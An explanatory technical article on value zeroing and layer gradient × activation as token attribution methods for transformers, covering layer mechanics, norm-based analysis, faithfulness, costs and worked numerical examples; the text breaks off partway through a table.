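# Value Zeroing and Layer Gradient × Activation as Token Attribution Methods for Transformers

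## How a transformer layer mixes tokens, and what an attribution score claims

A token attribution scores how much each token (a word or a piece of a word) contributed to a model's output, or to the vector that the model computed for another token. Value zeroing and layer gradient × activation are two ways to compute such scores inside a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the neural network design that most language models now use. Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero in one attention layer and measures how much another token's representation changes. Layer gradient × activation multiplies a token's hidden state at a chosen layer by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that state, then reduces the product to one number per token. To interpret either score, we need to know what the rest of the layer does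 with value vectors and hidden states.

### One layer in order

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its input embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. BERT-base, which much of the attribution literature uses for experiments, has 12 layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token position and returns one vector per position. A token's hidden state, or activation, is the vector at its position after a given layer. Let $i$ be the token that receives information and $j$ the token that gives it. Let $x_i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ be the vectors that enter and leave the layer, respectively, at position $i$.

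Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. It runs as several heads in parallel, and in head $h$ three learned matrices turn each incoming vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i^h = x_i W_Q^h + b_Q^h, \qquad k_j^h = x_j W_K^h + b_K^h, \qquad v_j^h = x_j W_V^h + b_V^h$$

The query of the receiving token and the key of the giving token fix the attention weight between them. The head takes their dot product, divides it by the square root of $d_h$, the number of entries in a key, and applies a softmax, which turns the results for all giving tokens into positive numbers that sum to one:

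$$\alpha_{i,j}^h = \frac{\exp(q_i^h \cdot k_j^h / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^h \cdot k_m^h / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, with these weights as coefficients. The layer then joins the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output projection $W_O$. Giving each head its own slice of that matrix, $W_O^h$, and adding up the results comes to the same thing:

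$$z_i^h = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^h v_j^h, \qquad a_i = \sum_h z_i^h W_O^h$$

Queries and keys determine how much token $j$ contributes to token $i$, and the value vector determines what it contributes. Value zeroing uses this separation by setting $v_j^h$ to zero and leaving the attention weights unchanged.

After attention comes a residual connection, which adds the original $x_i$ back to $a_i$. Layer normalization (LN) then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales and shifts the result with learned parameters. A feed-forward network (FFN), two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them, processes each position separately and has a residual connection and a normalization of its own:

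$$u_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + a_i), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}(u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(u_i))$$

In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) explain why token attribution should account for the feed-forward network, even though it never reads another position. The network's input $u_i$ is already a mixture of several tokens, and a nonlinear function can amplify one token's contribution and damp another's, so the token that dominated $u_i$ need not dominate $\tilde{x}_i$. Feed-forward networks also hold about two-thirds of a layer's parameters in models such as BERT and GPT. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the ranking of token-to-token contributions before and after the feed-forward network, on a scale where 0 means an unchanged ranking and 1 means no correlation. The average change was 0.21 in BERT-base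 and 0.15 in GPT-2, with larger changes in particular layers.

Context mixing is the overall incorporation of information from other tokens into one token's representation within a layer. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), Mohebbi and colleagues proposed value zeroing to measure it.

### Which positions can read which

In an encoder-only model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, every position attends to tokens on both sides, so $j$ ranges over the whole input. These are usually masked language models, trained to predict words that a placeholder has replaced.

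Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 predict the next token from the ones before it, so attention at position $i$ covers only that position and earlier ones. The layer enforces this by setting the query-key products for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. A later token therefore has no influence on an earlier one for an attribution method to find.

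The original transformer was an encoder-decoder model for translation. Its encoder attends to the source sentence in both directions. Its decoder generates the target sentence one token at a time, with the same restriction to earlier positions. The decoder also has a cross-attention step, in which $i$ is a target position and $j$ a source position. The query comes from the decoder, and the keys and values from the encoder's output. Each source word's vector already contains information from neighbouring words when cross-attention uses it.

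### Where the normalization sits

The equations for $u_i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ above are those of a post-norm layer, which normalizes after each residual addition. A pre-norm layer normalizes the input of attention and of the feed-forward network instead, and leaves the residual path alone:

$$u_i = x_i + a_i(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(u_i))$$

Here $a_i(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is the attention output computed from normalized vectors. The model applies one more normalization after its last layer. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the two designs in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* and showed that pre-norm keeps gradients well-behaved at the start of training, so engineers can drop the slow warm-up that post-norm models need.

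BERT and RoBERTa are post-norm, while GPT-2 and Llama 3 are pre-norm. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) likewise treats post-norm as a design that modern transformers have abandoned. Gemma 2 uses a newer arrangement, described in *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), that normalizes both the input and the output of attention and of the feed-forward network before the residual addition.

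The placement matters for attribution because it affects how large hidden states become. In models trained by Kim and colleagues, hidden-state variance stayed roughly constant across depth under post-norm but grew exponentially under pre-norm. When $x_i$ is very large, the same attention output $a_i$ turns it by a smaller angle. Much of the evidence on value zeroing comes from post-norm encoders, so its numbers may not carry over to recent decoders.

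### Attention weights and the first repair

Many studies have read attention weights as attributions. The weights look suited to this because the model already computes one for every pair of tokens, and they sum to one.

However, token $j$'s contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a single head gives token 1 a weight of 0.8 and token 2 a weight of 0.2, and that after the output projection their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 3. The vectors that enter the sum then have lengths 0.08 and 0.6, so token 2 contributes 7.5 times as much as token 1 despite having a quarter of its weight.

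Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that BERT routinely does something close to this. Earlier work had reported that BERT puts very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a text segment, and that changing those weights did not affect its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the transformed value vectors and found a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length for separator tokens, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors and the two cancelled. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so weight and length were almost unrelated. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the weights showed no such pattern. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through their value vectors, which an analysis of weights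 alone cannot detect.

Their remedy, norm-based attention analysis, scores token $j$ by the length of the vector it actually adds. Since the output projection is linear, $a_i$ splits exactly into one vector per giving token, and the score is

$$N_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_h \alpha_{i,j}^h \, v_j^h W_O^h \Big\rVert$$

Kobayashi and colleagues tested norms on a German-to-English translation model. They used weights and norms separately to link each target word to a source word, then compared the links with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with norms. These figures count a link as correct if the source word matches the target word that the decoder has just read in. Earlier layers align source words with that word, but later layers align them with the target word about to be output, so the error rates averaged over all layers are much higher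 (68.5 with weights and 60.4 with norms). *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) combined the scores of all layers by rollout, which multiplies the per-layer score matrices in layer order. On a sentiment task, the rank correlation with a gradient-based attribution was −0.11 for weights and 0.44 for norms. Norms did clearly better on this measure, but the accuracy of the gradient-based attribution is itself disputed.

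Norms measure a vector's length but not its direction, so two long vectors pointing in opposite directions each get a high score even where they cancel in the sum. Norms also cover only the computation up to $a_i$, which leaves out the residual connection, the normalizations and the feed-forward network. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this omits by computing the share of a token's new vector that comes from other tokens rather than the token itself. For BERT-base, the average share was 97.1% by weights and 85.2% by norms. It dropped to 22.3% with the residual connection included, and to 18.8% with the first layer normalization as well.

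Mohebbi and colleagues object to the conclusion that BERT mostly preserves tokens and mixes them little. They argue that the vector on the residual path already carries context mixed in by earlier layers, so counting it as the token's "own" contribution is misleading. The objection seems right about what a hidden state contains, but the 18.8% still measures how much new mixing one attention step adds.

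Adding components one at a time does not steadily improve the score, either. In the sentiment comparison by Modarressi and colleagues, including the residual connection raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.73. Adding the first normalization lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. Their final version still omits the direct effect of the feed-forward network, because the network is nonlinear and its output cannot be split exactly into one vector per token. Value zeroing needs no such split because it recomputes the layer's output, including the feed-forward network.

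### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for judging explanations such as attribution scores, which researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. The paper's worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend is worse off with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it than with no account at all.

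They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of the explanation or on human-provided correct answers, since both bring in what people think the model ought to do. By that rule, the word-alignment result above is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. A translation model could produce the right word by relying on words that no human aligner would link to it, and a faithful score would then do worse on the alignment test.

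Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map of token scores as a testable claim about which parts of the input mattered more. Erasing the highest-scoring tokens should change the model's decision, and erasing the lowest-scoring ones should not. The claim also assumes that tokens contribute independently of one another, an assumption they state but do not endorse. Language often violates it. How "good" affects a verdict on a film depends on whether "not" precedes it, and a single score per word cannot show this dependence. Since any explanation simplifies the model, it is always possible to find an input on which the explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and inputs, instead of asking whether an explanation is faithful or not.

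### Removal and gradients

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) sorts attribution methods into those that read a signal the model already produces (such as attention weights), those that perturb the model, and those that use gradients. It places value zeroing among the perturbation methods.

Removal-based attribution removes part of the input or of a layer's computation, reruns the computation and measures the change. The simplest version replaces one input token with a placeholder and uses the drop in the probability of the correct answer as that token's score. Every such method needs a baseline, a reference value that represents the token's absence, and the score depends on which baseline is chosen. Mohebbi and colleagues point out that removing a token's whole vector from a layer's input also changes its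 query and key, which shifts the attention weights among the remaining tokens. The measured change then reflects both the loss of the token's information and a shift in how much the other tokens contribute. Zeroing only the token's value vector keeps the attention weights in that layer fixed.

Gradient-based attribution measures, without altering the input, how fast the output would change if a given vector changed slightly. One backward pass through the model gives this rate for every token, whereas removal needs a separate computation for each. Kobayashi and colleagues observed in 2020 that a gradient alone has the same defect as an attention weight alone. If $b$ is a sum of terms $k \cdot a$, the gradient of $b$ with respect to $a$ is $k$, whatever the size of $a$, so a tiny input with a large coefficient looks important. Multiplying the gradient by the input takes that size into account.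 Input × gradient does this at the input embeddings, and layer gradient × activation does it at a later hidden state. In a linear model, the product equals the term's contribution exactly. The softmax, normalizations and feed-forward networks make a transformer nonlinear, so there the product is an estimate from the slope at a single point.

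## How value zeroing is computed

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* treats attention as a soft lookup table in which queries are matched against keys and the value vectors are the entries. Value zeroing sets one of these entries to zero. The method handles one layer at a time and gives each layer its ordinary input, so a change in layer 3 never affects layer 4.

### The procedure

For one layer and one receiving token $i$, the steps are:

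1. Run the model on the sentence and store the layer's input vectors, attention weights, value vectors and outputs.
2. Pick a token $j$ and set its value vector $v_j^h$ to zero in every head $h$. Keep all queries, keys and attention weights as they were.
3. Recompute the layer's output at position $i$ from the weighted sum onwards, through the output projection, the residual connections, the normalizations and the feed-forward network. Call the result $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$.
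4. Take the cosine distance $C_{i,j}$ between this vector and the original output $\tilde{x}_i$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every $j$, including $i$ itself. This gives row $i$ of a token-to-token matrix.
6. Divide the row by its sum, so that the scores are positive and add up to one.

In symbols, steps 4 and 6 are

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \frac{\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j} \cdot \tilde{x}_i}{\lVert \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j} \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert}, \qquad S_{i,j} = \frac{C_{i,j}}{\sum_m C_{i,m}}$$

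Step 2 does not rerun the softmax, so the attention weights on the other tokens stay the same and sum to $1 - \alpha_{i,j}^h$.

The procedure leaves $x_j$ in the layer's input because deleting it would change the attention weights. Token $j$ still has a query, a key and a residual path, and other tokens still attend to it, but its zeroed value vector adds nothing to their attention outputs.

Because of the residual connection, the diagonal entry $C_{i,i}$ does not measure how much of token $i$ the layer preserves. When $j = i$, zeroing removes the token's contribution to its own attention output, but the residual connection still carries $x_i$ forward. $C_{i,i}$ can therefore be tiny in a layer that passes the token through almost unchanged.

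Dividing by the row sum turns distances into shares and discards the total. Multiplying every distance in a row by 1/100 would leave the shares unchanged, so readers cannot tell from a normalized row whether the layer mixed a lot of context into token $i$ or hardly any.

### What the zero takes out

Write $f_{i,j}$ for the vector that token $j$ adds to the attention output $a_i$:

$$f_{i,j} = \sum_h \alpha_{i,j}^h \, v_j^h W_O^h, \qquad a_i = \sum_j f_{i,j}$$

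Setting $v_j^h$ to zero in every head removes $f_{i,j}$ from this sum and changes nothing else in it. Norm-based attention analysis reports the length of this vector, $N_{i,j}$. Value zeroing subtracts the vector and runs the rest of the layer, which in a post-norm model is

$$u_i^{\neg j} = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + a_i - f_{i,j}), \qquad \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j} = \mathrm{LN}\big(u_i^{\neg j} + \mathrm{FFN}(u_i^{\neg j})\big)$$

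If the layer ended at the first residual addition and the distance were Euclidean, value zeroing would return $\lVert f_{i,j} \rVert$ exactly, because $x_i$ and the other tokens' vectors cancel in the difference.

Cosine distance departs from this even before the normalizations and the feed-forward network come in. It depends only on the angle between the two outputs, and for a small angle $\theta$ it is close to $\theta^2/2$. Let $\delta$ be the change in the layer's output and $\delta_\perp$ the part of it at right angles to $\tilde{x}_i$. Then

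$$C_{i,j} \approx \frac{\lVert \delta_\perp \rVert^2}{2 \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert^2}$$

The score grows with the square of the change in the output, so a token that changes the output half as much gets about a quarter of the score. The part of the change that only lengthens or shortens the output vector doesn't affect the score.

### A worked example

This example uses a layer with one head, two-dimensional vectors, no normalization, no feed-forward network, and an output projection that leaves vectors unchanged. Token $i$ attends to token A, token B and itself, and its residual path carries $(1, 0)$.

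| Giving token | Attention weight | Value vector | Vector added to $i$ | Length of that vector | Cosine distance after zeroing | Share of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.085 | 0.00016 | 0.15% |
| B | 0.3 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.106 | 99.1% |
| $i$ itself | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.00078 | 0.73% |

The original output is the residual plus the three added vectors, $(1.16, 0.66)$. Zeroing A leaves $(1.10, 0.60)$, which is about one degree from the original, and the distance rounds to 0.0002. Zeroing B leaves $(1.16, 0.06)$, at an angle of about 27 degrees and a distance of about 0.11. Token A's score is less than a six-hundredth of B's, even though A has twice the attention weight.

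Most of the reversal comes from the value vectors, and norm-based analysis would also show it. Measured by vector length, B contributes seven times as much as A and takes 76% of the row, while A takes 11% and the token itself takes 13%. Value zeroing raises B's share to 99% because of the squaring, and because A's vector points in nearly the same direction as the output while B's vector changes the output's direction. Both measures give the same ranking but very different proportions, which matters for any evaluation that sums scores instead of comparing ranks.

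Scores are also not additive across tokens. Zeroing A and B together gives $(1.10, 0)$, at a distance of 0.131 from the original, while the distances from zeroing each separately sum to 0.107. Measuring the contribution of a phrase, or of a word that the tokenizer has split, therefore requires zeroing all its value vectors at once.

### Does the choice of distance matter?

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* allows any distance that suits the model's representation space, and uses cosine because earlier studies had favoured it for text models. However, Timkey and van Schijndel had already shown in 2021 that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate both cosine and Euclidean comparisons between hidden states, so the result may reflect little of the other dimensions.

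"Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers" tests this on BERT, before and after fine-tuning. It normalizes the representations, as Timkey and van Schijndel recommend, and also repeats the experiment with Euclidean distance and with a distance based on Spearman's rank correlation. In each case, the score that value zeroing gives to the word that determines the correct answer follows the same pattern across layers. The paper suggests this is because value zeroing compares a token's vector with an altered version of itself, while studies that compare the vectors of different tokens are more exposed to dimensions that distort the whole space.

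For BERT there is also a simpler reason to expect Euclidean and cosine distance to agree. Before its learned rescaling and shift, the normalization that ends a post-norm layer gives every output the same length, $\sqrt{d}$ for vectors with $d$ entries. For two vectors of that length

$$\lVert \tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j} \rVert^2 = 2d \, C_{i,j}$$

When layer outputs have equal length, Euclidean distance is a constant times the square root of cosine distance, so the two rank tokens identically. BERT's learned rescaling makes this approximate, but the two still agree almost by construction. Their agreement in BERT is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that they would agree in pre-norm models such as GPT-2 or Llama 3, whose layer outputs vary in length. In those models, a token can make the output much longer without changing its direction, and only Euclidean distance would reflect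 that. The check also compared layer-level patterns, so it doesn't show that individual tokens' shares agree, and the square root makes those shares considerably more even.

### Decoders, cross-attention and speech

The procedure does not require an encoder layer. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied it to speech recognition models, some with a decoder and some without, in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. They used French words that sound alike but differ in spelling, such as *livre* and *livres*, where the model has to use another word in the sentence to tell singular from plural.

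These models are pre-norm, so zeroing $v_j$ gives

$$u_i^{\neg j} = u_i - f_{i,j}, \qquad \tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j} = f_{i,j} + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(u_i)) - \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(u_i^{\neg j}))$$

In a pre-norm layer, removing a vector from the attention output subtracts that same vector from the layer's output and can also change what the feed-forward network adds. In a post-norm layer, the effect of the removal passes through two normalizations before it reaches the layer's output.

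An encoder-decoder model has three places where tokens mix, and Mohebbi and colleagues compute a separate score for each:

- Within the encoder, $i$ and $j$ are both stretches of audio.
- Within the decoder, $i$ is the text token under construction and $j$ an earlier text token. Later tokens have an attention weight of zero, so zeroing their values changes nothing and half the matrix is empty.
- In cross-attention, $i$ is a text token and $j$ a stretch of audio. Zeroing the values in this step leaves the decoder's self-attention as it was.

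Scores for the audio and scores for the earlier text are in separate rows, so normalizing a row shows how token $i$'s reliance is distributed within the audio or within the earlier text, but not between the two.

Speech adds a problem of granularity. A speech encoder has one position per short slice of audio, called a frame, and a word in this dataset covers 19 frames on average (369 milliseconds). The researchers used an alignment tool to find each word's start and end time and converted these to frame numbers. To score word $j$ for word $i$, they zero the value vectors of all frames in $j$ together, measure the cosine distance at each frame of $i$, and average:

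$$S_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{n \in \mathcal{I}} C(\tilde{x}_n, \tilde{x}_n^{\neg j})$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of frames in word $i$ and $C$ is the cosine distance. Zeroing whole words also takes much less computation than zeroing individual frames. Whisper, one of the model families in the study, pads every recording to 30 seconds (1,500 frames), so a frame-by-frame matrix would have 2.25 million entries in each layer.

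The formula averages over the receiving word's frames but not the giving word's, so a long giving word can score higher simply because more of its frames are zeroed. For attention weights and norms, the same study averages over both sets of frames. Its norm-based score also takes the norm of each head's contribution before averaging, so two heads that cancel each other both count. Value zeroing removes all heads' contributions together, so such cancellation lowers the score. A comparison between the methods in this study therefore reflects these choices as well as the difference between measuring a contribution's norm and recomputing the output without it.

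### The implementation in Inseq

Most people who want to use value zeroing on a text generator will find it in Inseq, a Python library that applies attribution methods to decoder-only and encoder-decoder models. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) lists value zeroing among the methods that can attribute at intermediate layers.

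Inseq's *Attribution Methods* page documents the options. Users can choose cosine distance (the default) or Euclidean distance. By default the method zeroes all heads in every layer, but users can restrict it to one head, a range or list of heads, or a different set of heads for each layer. The method in the original paper always zeroes every head, so scoring a subset of heads is an extension. Users can choose the heads separately for encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and cross-attention. The result has one score for each combination of attributed token, generated token and layer, and users either select a layer or aggregate over layers. For encoder-decoder models, two more options control whether the output also includes the scores from encoder and decoder self-attention.

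Inseq's *v0.6.0* release notes include an example that zeroes only the cross-attention values of an English-to-French translation model by passing empty settings for the encoder's and the decoder's self-attention. The reference page, however, describes the decoder setting as unused for encoder-decoder models. Because these accounts conflict, users who need cross-attention in isolation should check what the library does with their own model. A later entry in Inseq's change log records a fix for a bug that made value zeroing unusable with SDPA, an optimized attention routine that some models, such as Gemma, use by default. Before the fix, users had to switch those models to the plain attention code.

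Inseq's code collects value zeroing scores only at the last generation step. This is sufficient in a decoder because earlier positions do not attend to later ones, so the rows for earlier tokens are still valid once the text is complete. Unlike gradient methods, which require a chosen output, the code does not use the token that the model predicted. Value zeroing compares hidden states, so the map for a given text is the same whichever next word the user wants to explain.

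### What it costs

The feed-forward network takes up most of the computation in a layer, so the work can be estimated by counting how often the network runs on a single position. An ordinary pass over $n$ tokens runs it $n$ times per layer. A full value zeroing matrix needs $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ for every pair $(i, j)$, which takes $n^2$ runs per layer. For a 20-token sentence in BERT-base, which has 12 layers, this adds 4,800 runs to the 240 of an ordinary pass, roughly the work of 20 extra passes. In a decoder-only model with the same length and number of layers, $j$ never comes after $i$, which reduces the number of pairs to $n(n+1)/2$ and the total to 2,520 runs.

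Scoring all tokens for a single target position, such as one masked word or the last position of a prompt, takes much less computation than scoring them for every position. Only the target position's output has to be recomputed for each $j$, which takes $n$ feed-forward runs per layer, the same number as one ordinary pass. The queries, keys, values and attention weights are already stored. In a layer like BERT's, where the feed-forward network's inner vectors are four times as wide as the hidden state, each $j$ requires about $9d^2$ multiplications ($d^2$ for the output projection and $8d^2$ for the feed-forward network). An ordinary pass requires about $12d^2$ per position, plus the query-key products. One row in every layer therefore takes less computation than one extra forward pass, however long the text. Deleting input tokens one at a time and watching the model's output would take $n$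 full passes.

This saving applies only to scores within a single layer. Rollout multiplies whole matrices, so computing a rolled-out score for even one target requires the other positions' rows in every layer below the top one.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe value zeroing as computationally heavy because it "requires many forward passes". They timed it on film reviews from the IMDb dataset, where the model answers with the single word "Positive" or "Negative":

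| Method | Seconds per review, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 |
| Input × gradient | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.45 |
| ReAGent (replaces tokens with plausible alternatives) | 17.50 |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 |

They ran value zeroing through Inseq with its default settings, and the timing suggests that this computed a full matrix. Value zeroing took 146 times as long as attention weights, which need about one pass. A baseline with uniformly random scores, which keeps each word with an average probability of one half, kept 80 words per review. This implies that reviews had about 160 words, so value zeroing took roughly one pass per word. The estimate is crude because tokens outnumber words and the prompt adds more tokens, but it is consistent with the $n$ extra passes needed for a full matrix.

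The statement about many forward passes is thus fair for Inseq's default output and for any complete token-to-token map, but not for the method in general. A sentiment classifier that answers in one word has one target position, and a purpose-built implementation could score it at every layer with less arithmetic than one additional forward pass. This estimate counts operations rather than measuring time, and real hardware would add overhead, but a gap of two orders of magnitude is large enough to absorb considerable overhead.

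Value zeroing measures distances between hidden states within one layer, not changes in the prediction. A token can move a hidden state a long way in a direction that the rest of the model ignores. Huang and Chan also suggest that value zeroing should in theory be the upper bound in tests that delete tokens and track the prediction's probability, but they base this on the incorrect claim that it directly measures the effect of zeroing on the prediction.

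### Blocking an attention edge is a different intervention

Value zeroing is easy to confuse with cutting the connection from $j$ to $i$. Inseq's release notes call it "equivalent" in effect to Attention Knockout (Geva et al., 2023), but with the value vector set to zero instead of the attention weight. Whether this is right depends on when in the computation the attention weight becomes zero.

Setting $\alpha_{i,j}^h$ to zero in every head after the softmax, with the other weights unchanged, gives token $i$ the same layer output as setting $v_j^h$ to zero, because the product $\alpha_{i,j}^h v_j^h$ is zero in both cases. But attention edges are usually blocked before the softmax, by setting the query-key product to minus infinity, as a decoder does for later positions. The remaining weights then increase because they must still sum to one.

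In the worked example, blocking A in this way raises B's weight from 0.3 to 0.75 and the token's own weight from 0.1 to 0.25. The output becomes $(1.25, 1.5)$, at a cosine distance of 0.064 from the original. Zeroing A's value gave a distance of 0.00016, about 400 times less. Nearly all of the larger distance comes from the extra 0.45 of weight that B receives, rather than from the loss of what A supplied. For B, the two interventions roughly agree (0.099 for blocking, 0.106 for zeroing), because A's value vector is so short that it adds little when its weight grows. A therefore appears about two-thirds as important as B under blocking, but negligible under value zeroing.

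Both numbers are correct. Blocking measures how the output would change if token $i$ could not attend to $j$ and spread its attention over the other tokens instead. Value zeroing measures what $j$ contributed under the attention weights the model actually used, which is what context mixing refers to.

*ATMAN* (2023), an attribution method for generative models, also belongs with the blocking methods. It multiplies attention scores by a factor before the causal mask and softmax, so reducing one token's scores changes the other tokens' attention weights.

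The two interventions also have different effects when the altered pass continues into later layers. Cutting the edge from $j$ to $i$ removes $j$'s value only from the attention output at $i$, while zeroing $v_j$ removes it from the output at every position, including $j$. This difference does not affect $\tilde{x}_i$ within a single layer, because the altered outputs at other positions cannot reach $i$ until the next layer.

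## How layer gradient × activation is computed

Unlike value zeroing, layer gradient × activation starts from the model's prediction. Its core operation, multiplying a vector by the gradient at that vector, predates the transformer.

### From word embeddings to hidden layers

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, used this product to find the sentences that mattered most to a classifier of film reviews. Their network combined word embeddings into one vector per sentence, then used the sentence vectors to classify the review as positive or negative. They scored each word by the dot product of its embedding with the gradient at that embedding, and each sentence by the same product at its sentence vector. Because the network computes the sentence vectors, the sentence score was already gradient × activation at a hidden layer. A separate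 classifier given only the top-scoring fifth of each review's sentences reached 82.84% accuracy, compared with 83.04% on full reviews and 73.20% on a random fifth.

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. It also derives the product at inner layers from an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output value and passes it back through the network, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to activation times weight. Each split divides by the receiving neuron's activation, but the split one layer up has already multiplied by that activation, so the two cancel. This leaves the neuron's own activation times the weights on the paths from it to the output, and those weights make up the gradient. The two methods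 are equivalent if the network's activation functions are piecewise linear and the splits include the bias terms.

Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch, lists the method as Layer Gradient X Activation in its *Algorithm Descriptions*. Researchers still use it on language models. For example, *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) includes it among six methods for models in clinical neuroscience.

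### The procedure

Write $x_j^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state of token $j$ after layer $\ell$, and $x_j^{(0)}$ for its input embedding. The steps are:

1. Choose a single number $F$ from the model's output. It can be a word's logit (the raw score that the model gives the word before the final softmax), its probability, or the difference between two words' logits.
2. Run the model forward and store the hidden states.
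3. Run backpropagation from $F$ to get the gradient at each hidden state.
4. Multiply each hidden state by its gradient, entry by entry.
5. Reduce the resulting vector to one number per token, usually by adding up its entries or by taking its length (the L2 norm).

With the sum as the reduction, this gives

$$g_j^{(\ell)} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j^{(\ell)}}, \qquad A_j^{(\ell)} = x_j^{(\ell)} \odot g_j^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_j^{(\ell)} = \sum_{m=1}^{d} x_{j,m}^{(\ell)} \, g_{j,m}^{(\ell)}$$

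where $\odot$ is the elementwise product and $d$ the number of entries in a hidden state. The sum $s_j^{(\ell)}$ is the dot product of the hidden state and its gradient.

At $\ell = 0$ the hidden state is the input embedding, so the formula is input × gradient. Nourbakhsh and colleagues took their scores from the last encoder layer because scores from what they call the first layer would have duplicated input × gradient. That is true if they mean the embedding layer. After the first attention layer, each position contains information from other tokens, so the two methods differ.

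A smaller ambiguity affects models such as GPT-2 that add a position vector to each word's embedding. The gradient is the same for the word embedding and the sum, but the two vectors differ, so the score depends on which one the software multiplies by the gradient.

### What the product estimates

Hold the other tokens' hidden states at layer $\ell$ fixed and treat $F$ as a function of token $j$'s hidden state alone, written $x$ for short, with gradient $g$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the output near $x$ by a linear function:

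$$F(x + \delta) \approx F(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

Setting the hidden state to zero means $\delta = -x$, and rearranging gives

$$F(x) - F(0) \approx g \cdot x = s_j^{(\ell)}$$

The summed score therefore estimates how much the output would fall if the token's hidden state at that layer were zero. A positive score means the hidden state raises the output, and a negative score means it lowers the output.

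The score also has an exact interpretation. If we multiply the hidden state $x$ by a factor $t$, so that $t = 1$ gives the actual state and $t = 0$ gives the zeroed one, the derivative of $F(tx)$ with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ is $g \cdot x$. The score is therefore the rate at which the output changes as the hidden state begins to shrink. Using it to estimate the effect of zeroing the state means assuming that this rate stays constant down to zero.

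The estimate is exact if $F$ is linear along that path, up to a constant. Most of a transformer doesn't meet this condition. Llama 3's feed-forward networks, for example, use the SiLU function, $x / (1 + e^{-x})$. At an input of 2, SiLU returns 1.76 and has a slope of 1.09. The product of input and slope is 2.18, which is 24% more than the 1.76 that would be lost if the input were zero. Saturation and normalization cause larger errors, which a later section covers. The estimate is exact for a logit after the last normalization, because the logit is a linear function of the final vector. But at that point only the position that makes the prediction affects the logit, so every other token scores zero.

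Even when each token's score equals the effect of zeroing that token alone, the scores may not add up to the effect of zeroing all the tokens together. Suppose the output is the product of two numbers, $a = 2$ from one token and $b = 3$ from another. The gradients are 3 and 2, so both tokens score 6, and zeroing either one lowers the output by 6. Zeroing both also lowers it by 6, although the scores add up to 12. Such interactions are common in a transformer because attention multiplies weights computed from some tokens by values computed from others.

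Even if layer gradient × activation perfectly estimated how zeroing a token's whole hidden state changes the model's output, it would not reproduce value zeroing, which zeroes only the token's value vector and measures the change in another token's hidden state.

### Reducing the product to one number

The reduction in step 5 looks like bookkeeping, but it can reverse a ranking. Here are two tokens with two-dimensional hidden states:

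| Token | Activation | Gradient | Elementwise product | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | (0.5, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
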